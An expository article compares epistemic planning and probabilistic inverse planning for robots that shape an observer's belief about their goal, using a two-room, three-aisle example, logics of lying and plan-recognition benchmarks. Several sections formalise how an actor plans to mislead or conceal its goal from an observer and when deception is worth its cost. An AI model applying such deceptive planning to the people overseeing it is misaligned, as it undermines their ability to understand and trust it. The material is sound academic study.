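# Planning what an observer will believe about your goal: epistemic logic and inverse planning compared

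## The actor, the observer and three aims

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal. The goal is usually a state of the world, such as a robot being in the right room. An observer who sees which way the robot turns can draw conclusions about where it is heading. A planner that can predict those conclusions can also choose actions to produce them. Two families of formalism describe such choices. Epistemic planning uses the logic of knowledge and belief to express what the observer should end up believing as a logical formula. Probabilistic inverse planning uses the probabilities that the observer assigns to the robot's possible goals.

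Both approaches involve an actor and an observer. The *actor* plans and acts in view of the *observer*, who tries to infer the actor's *task goal*, which is what the actor wants to bring about in the world. The observer begins with a set of *candidate goals*, the task goals it considers possible. The actor may also have a *belief goal*, a condition it wants the observer's beliefs to satisfy. The observer only watches. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) surveyed this area of planning research in *Explicability?* and found only passive observers in the work they covered, none that moved to get a better view or interfered with the actor.

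An actor can have three aims for what the observer believes about the actor's task goal. *Legibility* is acting so that the observer comes to believe the true task goal. *Concealment*, which much of the literature calls obfuscation, is acting so that the observer cannot tell which candidate goal is the true one. *Misleading* is acting so that the observer comes to believe a false task goal.

Legibility and concealment are opposite ends of one scale if all that matters is how many candidate goals remain possible. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) treats them that way, using "k-ambiguous" plans for concealment and "j-legible" plans for legibility. Chakraborti and colleagues explain that the observations from a k-ambiguous plan are consistent with at least k candidate goals, and those from a j-legible plan with at most j. *Explainable Human-AI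 Interaction* (2024) illustrates concealment with a robot whose adversary receives only coarse satellite positions. The robot heads for its true goal along a four-step route that fits two goals equally well at that resolution.

Misleading does not fit on this scale, because a misled observer may have narrowed the candidates to a single wrong goal. Chakraborti and colleagues treat a plan as misleading when the observer finds a decoy goal more probable than the real one. They add that a deceptive plan always obfuscates. This is true if obfuscation means only that the observer fails to recognise the true goal, but not if it means that the observer is in doubt, since an observer who believes in a decoy may have no doubts. They also use "dissimulation" to mean hiding the truth in their summary table, but showing something false in their text.

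### A robot, two rooms and three aisles

The running example is a robot that must reach room A or room B. Its first move takes it into the left, centre or right aisle. The costs below are for the whole journey.

| First move | Total cost to reach A | Total cost to reach B |
|---|---|---|
| Left aisle | 6 | 8 |
| Centre aisle | 6 | 6 |
| Right aisle | 8 | 6 |

The robot's true goal is room A. The observer knows the layout and the costs and sees which aisle the robot enters, but does not know which room is its goal. The question is what the observer believes after the first move, because by the end of the journey the robot is in room A and there is little left to infer.

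Every aisle leads to both rooms, so an observer that rules out a goal only when no plan could still reach it would learn nothing from the first move. Some papers in the 2018 survey assume such an observer. To learn anything, the observer must expect the robot to favour efficient routes. The left aisle then suggests A, since a robot bound for B would waste 2 units by taking it. The right aisle suggests B for the same reason, and the centre aisle is equally good for either room. A robot that wants A therefore has some reason to go left to be legible, through the centre to conceal its goal, and right to mislead.

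In this layout, only misleading the observer makes the robot's plan less efficient (8 instead of 6). The example is simplified in this respect. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) computed legible plans for several standard planning problems and found that legibility generally reduced efficiency, though some problems left much more room for legibility than others.

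### Possible worlds, knowledge and belief

Epistemic logic represents an agent's uncertainty by listing the ways things might be, called *possible worlds*. Here, a possible world assigns true or false to every fact under discussion. At the start of the robot example, only one fact is in question, so two worlds are enough: the actual world, where the task goal is A, and another where it is B.

An *accessibility relation* is a set of arrows between worlds, and each agent has its own. An arrow for the observer from world w to world v means that the observer would consider v possible if w were actual. Before the robot moves, the observer has arrows from each world to both worlds. The actor has only an arrow from each world to itself, because it knows its own goal.

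The operators K ("knows") and B ("believes") come with a subscript for the agent, here *a* for the actor and *o* for the observer. Both follow one rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces to Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962: Kₒφ is true at a world if φ is true at every world that the observer's arrows reach from there. So Kₒ(goal = A) is false at the start, since one arrow leads to a world where the goal is B. Operators can also stand inside one another. The formula

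Kₒ(Kₐ(goal = A) ∨ Kₐ(goal = B))

is true at the start: the observer does not know the goal, but knows that the actor does. To check it, follow the observer's two arrows and notice that at either end the actor has a single arrow, looping back. The formula has *nesting depth* two, because a K for one agent stands inside a K for the other.

Logics of knowledge and belief differ in the patterns of arrows they permit. The usual logic of knowledge, S5, requires an equivalence relation, which means that every world has an arrow to itself, every arrow has another going back, and two arrows in a row imply a direct one. The first requirement makes knowledge infallible, because the actual world is always among those the agent considers possible, so whatever holds in all of them is true.

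The usual logic of belief, KD45, drops that requirement and is named after its axioms. Under K, an agent who believes φ and believes that φ implies ψ also believes ψ. D requires at least one arrow out of every world, so that the agent never believes a contradiction. Under 4, agents believe that they have the beliefs they have, and under 5, they believe that they lack the beliefs they lack. Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, object to axiom 4 with the case of an employer who professes gender equality but keeps hiring from one gender. The objection matters little when the beliefs in question are about somebody else's goal.

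Suppose now that the goal is A, but the observer's arrows from both worlds lead only to the world where the goal is B. Then Bₒ(goal = B) is true, so the observer has a false belief. KD45 permits this pattern, but S5 does not. Knowledge is enough to express legibility, where the observer comes to know the goal, and concealment, where the observer fails to know it. Misleading therefore requires belief, because an observer cannot know something false.

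### How an action changes beliefs

Arrows and worlds describe a moment. *Dynamic epistemic logic* (DEL) adds actions, and its central idea, which Baltag, Moss and Solecki put forward in 1998, is that uncertainty about what is happening has the same shape as uncertainty about how things are. An action is an *event model*. As Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, defines it, an event model has four parts:

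- a set of events, each of which might be what is occurring;
- a precondition for each event, which must be true for the event to occur;
- a postcondition for each event, which is what the event makes true;
- an accessibility relation for each agent, in which an arrow from event e to event f means that when e occurs, the agent takes f to be possibly what is occurring.

The *product update* combines the current worlds with an event model. The new worlds are all pairs of a current world and an event whose precondition holds in that world. Each pair keeps the old world's facts, except where the event's postcondition changes them. An agent has an arrow from one pair to another exactly when it had an arrow from the first world to the second and has one from the first event to the second. The new actual world is the old one paired with the event that really occurred.

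For example, a coin lies heads up under a cup, and neither agent knows which side is showing. While the observer looks away, the actor lifts the cup, sees heads and puts the cup back. The event model has two events: *peek*, whose precondition is that the coin shows heads, and *nothing*, which has no precondition. Neither has a postcondition, because neither changes the coin. From *peek*, the actor has an arrow only to *peek*, while the observer, who doesn't suspect a peek, has an arrow only to *nothing*. From *nothing*, both agents have arrows only to *nothing*. The two worlds, heads and tails, and the two events make four pairs, and the update discards the pair of tails and *peek* because tails doesn't meet the precondition of *peek*.

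| World after the update | What the actor considers possible | What the observer considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| heads, *peek* (actual) | heads, *peek* | heads, *nothing*; tails, *nothing* |
| heads, *nothing* | heads, *nothing*; tails, *nothing* | heads, *nothing*; tails, *nothing* |
| tails, *nothing* | heads, *nothing*; tails, *nothing* | heads, *nothing*; tails, *nothing* |

In the actual world, the actor now believes that the coin shows heads. The observer is still unsure about the coin and falsely believes that the actor is unsure too. Both agents began with S5 arrows, but after the update for the actor's unnoticed glance, the observer has no arrow from the actual world to itself, so the model now fits a logic of belief rather than one of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* works through the same structure with a secret message instead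 of a coin.

The actor's glance would need a different event model if the observer were less trusting. If the observer sees the cup go up but cannot see the coin, the two events are *sees heads* and *sees tails*, which only the actor can tell apart. The observer then learns that the actor knows which side is up, and nobody believes anything false. *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) has an intermediate case, in which Bob cannot tell whether Anne has read a letter. That case needs three events (she does not read it, she reads that p is true, she reads that p is false) and increases the number of worlds from two to four. An event model therefore includes both the physical act and what each agent thinks is happening, and the modeler has to specify what each agent thinks.

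An act that changes the facts needs postconditions. *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (Bolander and Andersen, 2011) adapts a test from child psychology in which Sally leaves the room and Ann moves a marble from Sally's basket to a box. The event of moving the marble has the postcondition that the marble is no longer in the basket. In the paper's version, Sally knows that Ann might move the marble, so Sally's arrows link the event of moving it and the event of not moving it, and she ends up uncertain about where it is rather than mistaken.

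The standard update can only remove possibilities, a weakness that matters when the aim is to mislead. Belardinelli and Zhang describe Alice, who believes that she locked her office until Bob, whom she trusts, tells her that the door was open. The update removes every world she considered possible, which leaves her with no arrows. By the rule for the belief operator B, she now believes everything, including that the door is open and that it is not. The same would happen to an observer who has concluded that the robot wants goal B and then learns that it wants goal A. The usual repair is to rank worlds by plausibility and reorder them in response to new information instead of deleting them.

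### Making a formula true, or scoring a plan

Inverse planning gives each candidate goal a probability instead of using arrows, and revises it by Bayes' rule: the probability of a goal after some actions is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that an actor with that goal would take those actions. If two candidates start at one half each, and an actor with the first goal is three times as likely to take the observed action, the new probabilities, called the *posterior*, are three quarters and one quarter. The method calculates how likely an actor with each goal is to take an action by assuming that the actor is roughly rational, so a goal becomes less probable when the action would be a wasteful way to pursue it.

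Epistemic planning searches for actions that make a formula true. In Bolander's definition, a planning task consists of an initial state (worlds, arrows and a marking of which worlds may be actual), a set of available actions in the form of event models, and a goal formula. A solution is a finite sequence of actions, each applicable when its turn comes, after which the formula holds. His running example is a father collecting his daughter's birthday present from the post office. The goal formula requires that he be at home with the present wrapped and that his daughter not know he has it, written ¬K(has present). If she is at home and people see only what happens where they are, he has to wrap the present at the post office, because wrapping it in the living room would let her find out.

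Inverse planning scores actions by the posterior they produce. Persiani and Hellström express the actor's aim as "R's goal is that [O thinks that R's goal is G]", where R is the robot and O is the observer. They turn this into a comparison between a distribution that gives the true goal probability 1 and the distribution the observer would infer from the plan. The most legible plan is the one that achieves the true goal and brings the two distributions closest together. They also define a version that averages the score over every stage of the plan, with weights that can favour the early steps. They point out that the best-scoring plan may still leave the observer unsure, because the surroundings may offer no route that separates the goals well. An epistemic planner in the same surroundings would report that no plan makes the formula true.

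## The three aims as formulas about belief

In the robot example, gA stands for "the task goal is room A" and gB for "the task goal is room B". There are two initial worlds. Only gA is true in world A, which is the actual world, and only gB is true in world B. The robot can tell these worlds apart, but the observer cannot. The goal is an ordinary fact in this model, like the side a coin is showing, and no move changes it.

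The three aims are then conditions on the observer's belief operator Bₒ.

| Aim | Formula |
|---|---|
| Legibility | Bₒ gA |
| Concealment | ¬Bₒ gA ∧ ¬Bₒ gB |
| Misleading | gA ∧ Bₒ gB |

The formula for misleading contains gA because the belief that the goal is B would be correct if the robot wanted B.

The formula for concealment cannot be shortened to ¬Bₒ gA, because misleading the observer also satisfies that formula. An observer who is convinced of gB does not believe gA. A planner with ¬Bₒ gA as its belief goal could therefore return a plan that sends the robot down the right aisle, which would mislead the observer instead of leaving the observer in doubt.

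In Bolander's example, a father hides a birthday present from his daughter, and his goal has the short form, ¬K(has present). This form is enough because knowledge cannot be false. If he has the present, his daughter cannot know that he doesn't, so if she doesn't know that he has it, she doesn't know either way. She could still falsely believe that he doesn't have it, so a goal about belief needs the second conjunct to rule that out.

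With three rooms, even the longer formula is fairly weak. An observer who has ruled out room C but cannot choose between A and B does not believe that any particular room is the goal, so the robot counts as having concealed its goal. To keep every candidate goal open, an actor needs ¬Bₒ¬g for each goal g, which means that the observer still considers g possible. With two rooms, the two conditions are equivalent, because ruling out one room is the same as believing that the other is the goal.

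### Event models that fail

Entering the right aisle suggests that the goal is B, so a modeller might represent the move as a single event with the precondition gB, which both agents see. This makes the move impossible for a robot whose goal is A. Bolander defines an action as applicable only if every world that may be the actual one satisfies the precondition of some event that may be occurring. World A doesn't satisfy gB, and there is no other event. The modeller meant the precondition to express what the observer would conclude from the move, but in an event model it determines who can make the move.

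Without the precondition, any robot can enter the right aisle, so the observer learns nothing from seeing one do so. The update pairs both worlds with the event and keeps all the observer's arrows. The same happens for the other two aisles, so every first move conceals the goal.

No other precondition would help. At the start, the observer has an arrow from the actual world back to that world. If both agents recognise the one event that occurs, the update can delete other worlds, but it keeps the actual world and this loop, so the observer never comes to believe anything false about the goal. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011), a study of lying in dynamic epistemic logic, shows more generally that equivalence relations remain equivalence relations when worlds are deleted, whereas a successful lie leaves its victim with no loop at the actual world.

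### Separating the move from its interpretation

The solution is to let the observer's arrow lead from the event that occurs to a different event, as it did when the actor peeked at the coin. Each aisle gets two events:

- The *actual event* is that the robot enters the aisle. Its precondition is that the robot is at the entrance, and it does not mention the goal.
- The *interpreted event* is that the robot enters the aisle because the aisle is on a cheapest route to its goal. Its precondition is that the move is optimal for the task goal.

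Both events have the postcondition that the robot is in the aisle. The robot has an arrow from each event to itself. The observer's only arrow from each event goes to the interpreted event, so whichever event occurs, the observer believes the interpreted event is occurring.

The preconditions of the interpreted events come from the cost table. The left aisle is optimal only for A, so its precondition is gA. The right aisle is optimal only for B, so its precondition is gB. The centre aisle is optimal for both, so its precondition is gA ∨ gB.

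Suppose the robot, which wants A, enters the right aisle. Two worlds and two events make four pairs. The update discards the pair of world A and the interpreted event, because gB is false in world A, leaving three. The new actual world is world A paired with the actual event. Each of the observer's arrows from this pair must combine an old arrow from world A, which may lead to either world, with an arrow from the actual event, which leads only to the interpreted event. The only remaining pair that fits is world B with the interpreted event. Since gB is true there, the observer believes gB.

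| First move | Precondition of the interpreted event | What the observer considers possible afterwards | Formula that becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left aisle | gA | world A, interpreted | Bₒ gA |
| Centre aisle | gA ∨ gB | world A, interpreted; world B, interpreted | ¬Bₒ gA ∧ ¬Bₒ gB |
| Right aisle | gB | world B, interpreted | gA ∧ Bₒ gB |

The robot considers only the actual pair possible, so it still believes that its goal is A and correctly believes that the observer has reached the conclusion in the last column. This requires the two agents to have different arrows. If the robot also had an arrow from the actual event to the interpreted one, entering the right aisle would leave it with no accessible world, because it began certain of gA. Van Ditmarsch notes the same problem with treating a liar as part of her own audience, because she would have to believe her lie while already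 believing the opposite.

This encoding is an illustration built from the standard definitions of event models and the product update, not a published model of robot navigation. Its main limitation is that the modeller wrote the preconditions in the table's second column by hand, after looking up the costs and deciding that an aisle signals the goals for which it has the lowest cost. The update derives the observer's belief from those preconditions, but nothing in the logic derives the preconditions from the costs. If a new door reduced the cost of reaching A by the right aisle to 6, the observer in the model would still conclude B until someone edited the event. If the modeller decided that the observer tolerates 2 units of waste, all three preconditions would be gA ∨ gB, and no first move would inform or mislead the observer.

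*Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (Fabiano, 2021) describes two ways in which existing planners specify belief changes. Some fix the change for each type of action (altering the world, sensing or announcing) and work out the details from which agents can observe the action, which limits the model to the types provided. Others let the modeller write out every change by hand, but modellers easily omit or misstate some of the longer chains of who believes what about whom. Fabiano proposes a planner in which users define their own event models, including ones for lies and misconceptions, and the planner computes the consequences. Such a planner could include the two-event pattern as a ready-made type of action, but someone would still have to specify which goal the right aisle suggests.

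### When a misled observer sees the truth

The robot that misled the observer still has to reach room A. Suppose its second move is to turn out of the right aisle towards A, a move optimal only for A. The interpreted event for this move has the precondition gA. The observer considers only one world possible, and gB is true there, so the update discards the pair of that world and the interpreted event. The observer now has no arrows from the actual world.

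The observer now believes everything, including the contradiction ⊥, as Alice did after she heard about her office door. The formulas for legibility and misleading are therefore both true, and a planner that checked nothing else would accept this plan for either aim, even though the model no longer describes a sensible observer. Adding ¬Bₒ⊥ to the belief goal prevents this.

The misleading move left the observer's beliefs consistent, but the later, honest move made them inconsistent. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018), in *True Lies*, call a formula believable for an agent if the agent considers it possible. An agent who accepts a believable formula keeps at least one arrow. For the observer, gB was believable at the start, but gA was not believable after the robot took the right aisle. A planner could refuse every move whose interpretation the observer finds unbelievable, but then a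 robot that had misled the observer could never be seen turning towards its real goal.

The usual repair is to rank worlds by plausibility. In the resulting *plausibility model*, the observer believes whatever is true in all the highest-ranked worlds. In the robot example, the worlds with goals A and B start with equal rank. When the robot takes the right aisle, the world with goal B moves to the top, and when it then turns towards A, the world with goal A moves above it. Neither world is deleted, so the observer's beliefs always remain consistent.

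Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that a plausibility model already contains the ranking that determines how each agent would revise its beliefs. Epistemic planners usually work with a single model of worlds and arrows that has no such ranking, and Thielscher and Son ask how to revise that model directly. They start from the AGM postulates, conditions on rational belief change that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed for a single agent in 1985. Three of these matter most for the robot. After revision, the agent should believe the new information (Success). Its beliefs should be consistent if the new information is (Consistency). If the new information does not contradict its old beliefs, the agent should keep them all and believe whatever follows from the old and new information together (Vacuity). The multi-agent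 versions cover what each agent believes about the world but place almost no conditions on beliefs about beliefs.

Thielscher and Son's first operator, full-meet revision, satisfies all their versions of the AGM postulates. But if the new belief contradicts an old one, the operator starts again from a model in which no agent believes anything about the world beyond logical truths, then adds the new belief. When the observer learned that the goal was A, the robot would therefore stop believing that its own goal was A. Thielscher and Son regard the operator as a demonstration that the postulates are compatible, but as too strong for practical use.

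Their second operator, which uses an event model, has two cases. If the new belief is compatible with the old ones, the agent discards the worlds that conflict with it. Otherwise the agent keeps the worlds it considers possible and changes the facts in each just enough to make the new belief true. For example, the misled observer considers only one world possible, where the goal is B, and the operator changes it to a world where the goal is A. This operator also satisfies the AGM versions. But the other agents believe nothing has happened, so their beliefs about the world stay the same, and the robot would not realise that the observer had discovered its real goal. The operator therefore suits an observer who learns the truth in private better than one who learns it by watching the robot turn.

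Successive revisions are harder. Darwiche and Pearl added postulates for these in 1997, one of which requires that if a second piece of information contradicts the first, the agent should end up with the beliefs it would have had from the second alone. Full-meet revision violates this, and the event-based operator satisfies it only under restrictions. The event-based operator can fail in the robot example if the observer also believes that the robot carries a parcel if and only if it is going to A. An observer who sees only the turn towards A concludes that the goal is A and that there is a parcel. An observer who first sees the robot enter the right aisle concludes that the goal is B and that there is no parcel. On seeing the turn, this observer changes the goal in the remaining world to A but leaves the parcel out, and so keeps a false belief that came from the deception about the goal.

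Thielscher and Son state, with a short proof sketch, that a third operator satisfies every postulate. This operator changes the facts in all the worlds the agent considers possible, whether or not there is a contradiction. In the parcel example, it treats the two observers alike, but only because neither concludes that there is a parcel. The world where the goal was B becomes one where the goal is A and the parcel is still missing, even for the observer who was never misled. That appears to violate Vacuity, so the claim needs a fuller proof or a further restriction.

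### Logics of lying

Logics of lying also centre on the difference between what happens and what the observer thinks is happening. Van Ditmarsch calls an announcement of p truthful if the speaker believes p, a lie if she believes ¬p, and a bluff if she is unsure. These are three events in one event model. The speaker can tell them apart, but the addressee's arrows all lead to the truthful one, so the addressee comes to believe p and that the speaker believes p.

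In these terms, entering the left aisle is like truthfully announcing gA, and entering the right aisle is like lying that gB. Entering the centre aisle is like truthfully announcing gA ∨ gB, which the observer already believed, so concealment in this example involves no false message. Nor is it a bluff, because the robot knows its own goal. The comparison is limited because an announcement gets its content from what its words mean, whereas the choice of aisle has content only because the observer expects efficient travel.

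Van Ditmarsch's definition of a lie includes the intention to make the addressee believe it, but the logic leaves that intention out. The robot's model also omits the robot's intention, so it would be identical if the robot had entered the right aisle because somebody was mopping the left one.

He also distinguishes three types of addressee by how they respond to an announcement that contradicts their beliefs. Observers of all three types would treat the robot's first move the same way but differ on its second.

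| Type of addressee | After the right aisle | After the turn towards A |
|---|---|---|
| Believes everything, even at the price of inconsistency | believes gB | has no accessible world and believes everything |
| Sceptical: accepts only what is consistent with current beliefs | believes gB | still believes gB |
| Revises beliefs to accept new information consistently | believes gB | believes gA |

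The sceptical type needs an additional event for unbelievable announcements, and this event leaves the addressee's beliefs unchanged. The beliefs stay consistent, but a sceptical addressee makes a poor observer of robots, because the first move that suggests a goal fixes the observer's belief and no later move can correct it. All three types trust the speaker as long as the message is believable. Modelling observers who suspect the actor requires more deeply nested beliefs.

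Van Ditmarsch uses a riddle to show that an addressee's loss of all accessible worlds can also be informative. Anne and Bill each receive a natural number and know that the two numbers are consecutive. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says she knows Bill's number, but this is a lie because he might have 1 or 3. Bill thinks she has 2 or 4, and she could not know his number in either case, so her announcement leaves him with no accessible world. Van Ditmarsch models the reply "That's a lie" as Bill announcing that he believes a contradiction. If Bill had held 1, he would have believed Anne and concluded that she had 0, the only number that would have let her know his. Anne could not tell in advance whether her lie would work, because she did not know what Bill believed.

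The rules of the game are common knowledge, so Bill can be sure that Anne lied. The robot's observer can't be sure what happened when the turn towards A contradicts everything the observer believes. The robot could be deceptive, have misjudged the costs or have changed its mind. The model doesn't distinguish these causes, because it contains only the fact that no world fits.

A lie about beliefs can become true when someone believes it, unlike a lie about a plain fact such as the robot's goal. Ågotnes and colleagues give the example "p is true or you believe p", announced when p is false to someone who is unsure about p. The statement is false at first. The listener accepts it and discards the worlds where it is false, which leaves only worlds where p is true. The listener now believes p, so the statement is true. This matters to a planner whose belief goals include formulas about belief,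 since a move can make such a formula true by misrepresenting it.

### Finding the goal by search

In the two-event encoding, the modeller decided which goal each aisle suggests, but a planner can work this out instead. In *Epistemic Plan Recognition*, Shvo, Klassen and colleagues (2020) take the observer's perspective and infer the actor's goal by searching for plans that would explain its behaviour. The goal can be about what somebody believes.

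The problem consists of a set of facts, a set of agents that includes the observer and the actor, a set of actions, the observer's initial beliefs, a set of candidate goals and a sequence of observations. Every action has a separate description for each agent, because the actor may be wrong about what an action does. The observer's initial beliefs include beliefs about what the actor believes. An observation is an action, some visible facts or both. A solution is one candidate goal and a plan that accounts for the observations in order.

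Their main example is Alice, who wants to bring a cake to Eve's party as a surprise. Her goal is

at(Cake, Party) ∧ ¬B_Eve at(Cake, Party),

which means that the cake is at the party and Eve does not believe that it is. The observer sees Alice buy the cake, hide it in a dark bag and take the bag to the party. To recognise her goal, the observer has to reason that Alice expects Eve to notice her and the bag but to learn nothing about the cake. The second half of Alice's goal has the short form that was too weak for concealing the robot's goal. Here it is adequate, since the surprise also works if Eve is convinced that there is no cake.

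The definition does not require the plan to achieve the goal, because Alice may be mistaken. If she has the wrong address for the party, her plan achieves her goal according to her beliefs but not according to the observer's. Shvo and colleagues call such a plan *ill-formed*. A plan is *incoherent* if it fails according to both her beliefs and the observer's, as when Alice throws the cake away after buying it. A helpful observer should correct Alice when her plan is ill-formed. An incoherent plan suggests that the observer has misunderstood her and should ask.

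The observer can draw this distinction reliably only if its picture of Alice is good enough. Shvo and colleagues call the observer's beliefs about the actor *adequate* if, for every candidate goal and every plan that fits the observations, the observer believes that the actor thinks the plan will achieve the goal if and only if the actor does think so. They show that an observer with adequate beliefs never finds a plan incoherent when the actor believes it will work. The robot's observer needs adequate beliefs too. If the robot wrongly believed that the right aisle was its shortest way to A, it would take that aisle and the observer would conclude that its goal was B, even though the robot did not intend to deceive anyone.

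To rank the goals, Shvo and colleagues adapt a method that Ramírez and Geffner developed for ordinary plan recognition. For each candidate goal G, an epistemic planner searches for two plans that achieve G in the actor's eyes, one that fits the observations O and one that does not. With Δ as the cost of the first minus the cost of the second,

P(O | G) ≈ e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where β is a positive constant. The larger the extra cost of fitting the observations, the less probable they are under that goal. Bayes' rule, with equal prior probabilities, then gives the probability of each goal.

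In the robot example, suppose the observer sees the robot enter the left aisle. For goal A, the lowest-cost plan through that aisle and the lowest-cost plan that avoids it both cost 6, so Δ is 0. For goal B, the costs are 8 and 6, so Δ is 2 and A comes out as more probable. For the centre aisle, Δ is 0 for both goals, and for the right aisle it is 2 for A and 0 for B. The search thus uses plan costs to recover the associations that the modeller had to write into the event models. But the result is a probability, not a formula with Bₒ, so anyone using it to fill in the preconditions would still have to choose how improbable a goal must be before the observer rules it out.

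Shvo and colleagues ran the method with three existing epistemic planners: MEPK, Efp and RP-MEP, which translates the problem into ordinary planning. The test problems came from two domains. In Grapevine, an agent moves between the rooms of a villa and shares secrets with the guests. In Selective Communication, an agent moves along a corridor, and everyone in the same room or a neighbouring one hears what it shares. Each problem had seven candidate goals. The observations were a sample of 10, 40, 70 or 100 per cent of the actions in an optimal plan for the true goal. The table gives average times in seconds over ten problems with 70 per cent of the actions observed.

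| Domain | Nesting depth | RP-MEP | MEPK | Efp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grapevine, 2 guests, 3 rooms | 1 | 3.87 | 0.14 | 37.82 |
| Grapevine, 2 guests, 3 rooms | 3 | 591.43 | 0.41 | 37.82 |
| Grapevine, 4 guests, 5 rooms | 1 | 590.21 | 85.35 | not modelled |
| Grapevine, 4 guests, 5 rooms | 3 | 772.83 | 88.18 | not modelled |
| Selective Communication, 8 agents, 4 rooms | 1 | 77.63 | 0.61 | 457.21 |
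| Selective Communication, 8 agents, 4 rooms | 3 | 949.21 | 18.48 | 457.21 |

MEPK was the fastest in nearly every setting, but it exceeded the 30-minute limit on the larger Grapevine problems when the observer saw the whole plan. RP-MEP solved those in 598 seconds at depth 1 and 802 seconds at depth 3. The larger Grapevine problems could not be expressed for Efp.

All three planners computed optimal costs, so they were equally accurate on the problems they solved. The true goal was always among the most probable goals when at least 40 per cent of the actions were observed, and in 85 to 100 per cent of problems when 10 per cent were observed. This measure counts ties as successes, which inflates the results with few observations. Plans in the smaller Grapevine problems averaged four actions, so 10 per cent of a plan was less than one action.

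RP-MEP needed optimal plan costs. When it used a faster search that accepted any workable plan, its success rate fell to 32–37 per cent with a tenth of the actions observed, and reached only 71–88 per cent with all of them. The cost differences then reflected poor plans rather than how wasteful the observed actions were.

These tests assumed an observer with complete and correct beliefs, including beliefs about the actor. A separate test showed how much this assumption matters. Eve needs help and heads for where she believes Alice is, not knowing that Alice has moved. Bob watches Eve and knows where Alice is. In one version he also knows that Eve is unaware of the move, and in the other he wrongly thinks that she knows about it. Over 20 problems, the well-informed Bob gave Eve's true destination the highest probability in 90 per cent of cases after seeing 10 per cent of her actions, and in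 all cases after seeing 30 per cent. The misinformed Bob did so in 10 per cent and 15 per cent of cases at the same two points.

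## The three aims in probabilistic inverse planning

Inverse planning replaces the hand-written preconditions of the event models with a *likelihood*, the probability that an actor with a particular goal would make a particular move. A common choice is a likelihood that falls exponentially with cost:

P(m | g) = e^(−βc(m, g)) / Σ e^(−βc(m′, g))

Here c(m, g) is the cost of the whole journey to goal g when it begins with move m. The sum runs over all available moves m′, so the probabilities for each goal add up to 1. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the observer expects the actor to move at random, and at large β to take a lowest-cost route almost every time.

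With β = 1, the left and centre aisles each have weight e^(−6) for a robot bound for A, and the right aisle has weight e^(−8). Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. For B, the left and right probabilities are swapped. If the two rooms are equally probable at the start, Bayes' rule gives P(A) = 0.468 / (0.468 + 0.063), or 0.88, after the robot takes the left aisle.

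| First move | P(move \| A) | P(move \| B) | P(A) afterwards | P(B) afterwards | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left aisle | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Centre aisle | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Right aisle | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

The last column measures the observer's doubt as *entropy*, −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g), which is 0 when the observer is certain and 1 bit when two goals are equally probable.

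If a new door cuts the cost of reaching A by the right aisle to 6, the posterior changes without any editing. A robot bound for A now takes each aisle with probability one third, and P(A) after the right aisle rises from 0.12 to 0.42. P(A) after the centre aisle falls from 0.50 to 0.42, although that aisle's cost is unchanged for both goals. A robot bound for A now has three low-cost routes and one bound for B has only two, so taking either shared route is slightly stronger evidence for B than for A.

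The exponential is never zero, so no move can leave the observer with nothing to believe, whereas the turn towards A did so in the event model. Suppose the robot has taken the right aisle and then turns towards A, and a robot bound for A is 50 times as likely to make this turn as one bound for B. The turn multiplies the odds on A by 50 and raises P(A) from 0.12 to 0.87. A goal that has become improbable can always recover in this way unless its prior probability was zero.

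### The aims as objectives

The planner now maximises P(A) for legibility, the entropy of the posterior for concealment and P(B) for misleading. The best aisles are still left, centre and right, respectively.

With more than two rooms, entropy is a risky measure of concealment. Suppose the robot wants A and can produce either of two posteriors over rooms A, B and C: (0.5, 0.5, 0) or (0.1, 0.45, 0.45). The second has higher entropy, 1.37 bits against 1, but it makes the observer think the true goal, A, is the least probable of the three. If the actor wants the observer to consider every goal possible, it needs an additional condition, such as a minimum probability for each goal, just as the logical version needed ¬Bₒ¬g for each one.

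Because the aims are now numbers, the actor can trade them against the cost of the journey. For misleading, let the utility of a first move be

w · P(B) − cost of reaching A,

where w is the value to the robot, in units of cost, of making the observer certain of B. The centre aisle gives 0.5w − 6 and the right aisle 0.88w − 8. The right aisle is better only if the extra 0.38w exceeds the 2 extra units of cost, which means that w must be greater than about 5.3. Below that, the robot does best by taking the centre aisle and leaving the observer in doubt. The left aisle costs as much as the centre aisle and does less to suggest B, so it is never the best choice for this aim. Legibility and concealment are free in this layout, so any positive weight on them is enough.

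The price also depends on how efficient the observer expects the robot to be.

| β | P(B) after the right aisle | Entropy after the right aisle | w needed to prefer right to centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 4.1 |

An observer who expects near-perfect efficiency is easier to mislead because they treat a wasteful move as stronger evidence. But the threshold never drops below 4, because moving from the centre to the right aisle can raise P(B) by at most one half and always adds 2 units.

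### Origins of the likelihood

An early version of this account came from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. The same three researchers gave the fuller account that later planners build on. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write the inference as

P(Goal | Actions, Environment) ∝ P(Actions | Goal, Environment) · P(Goal | Environment).

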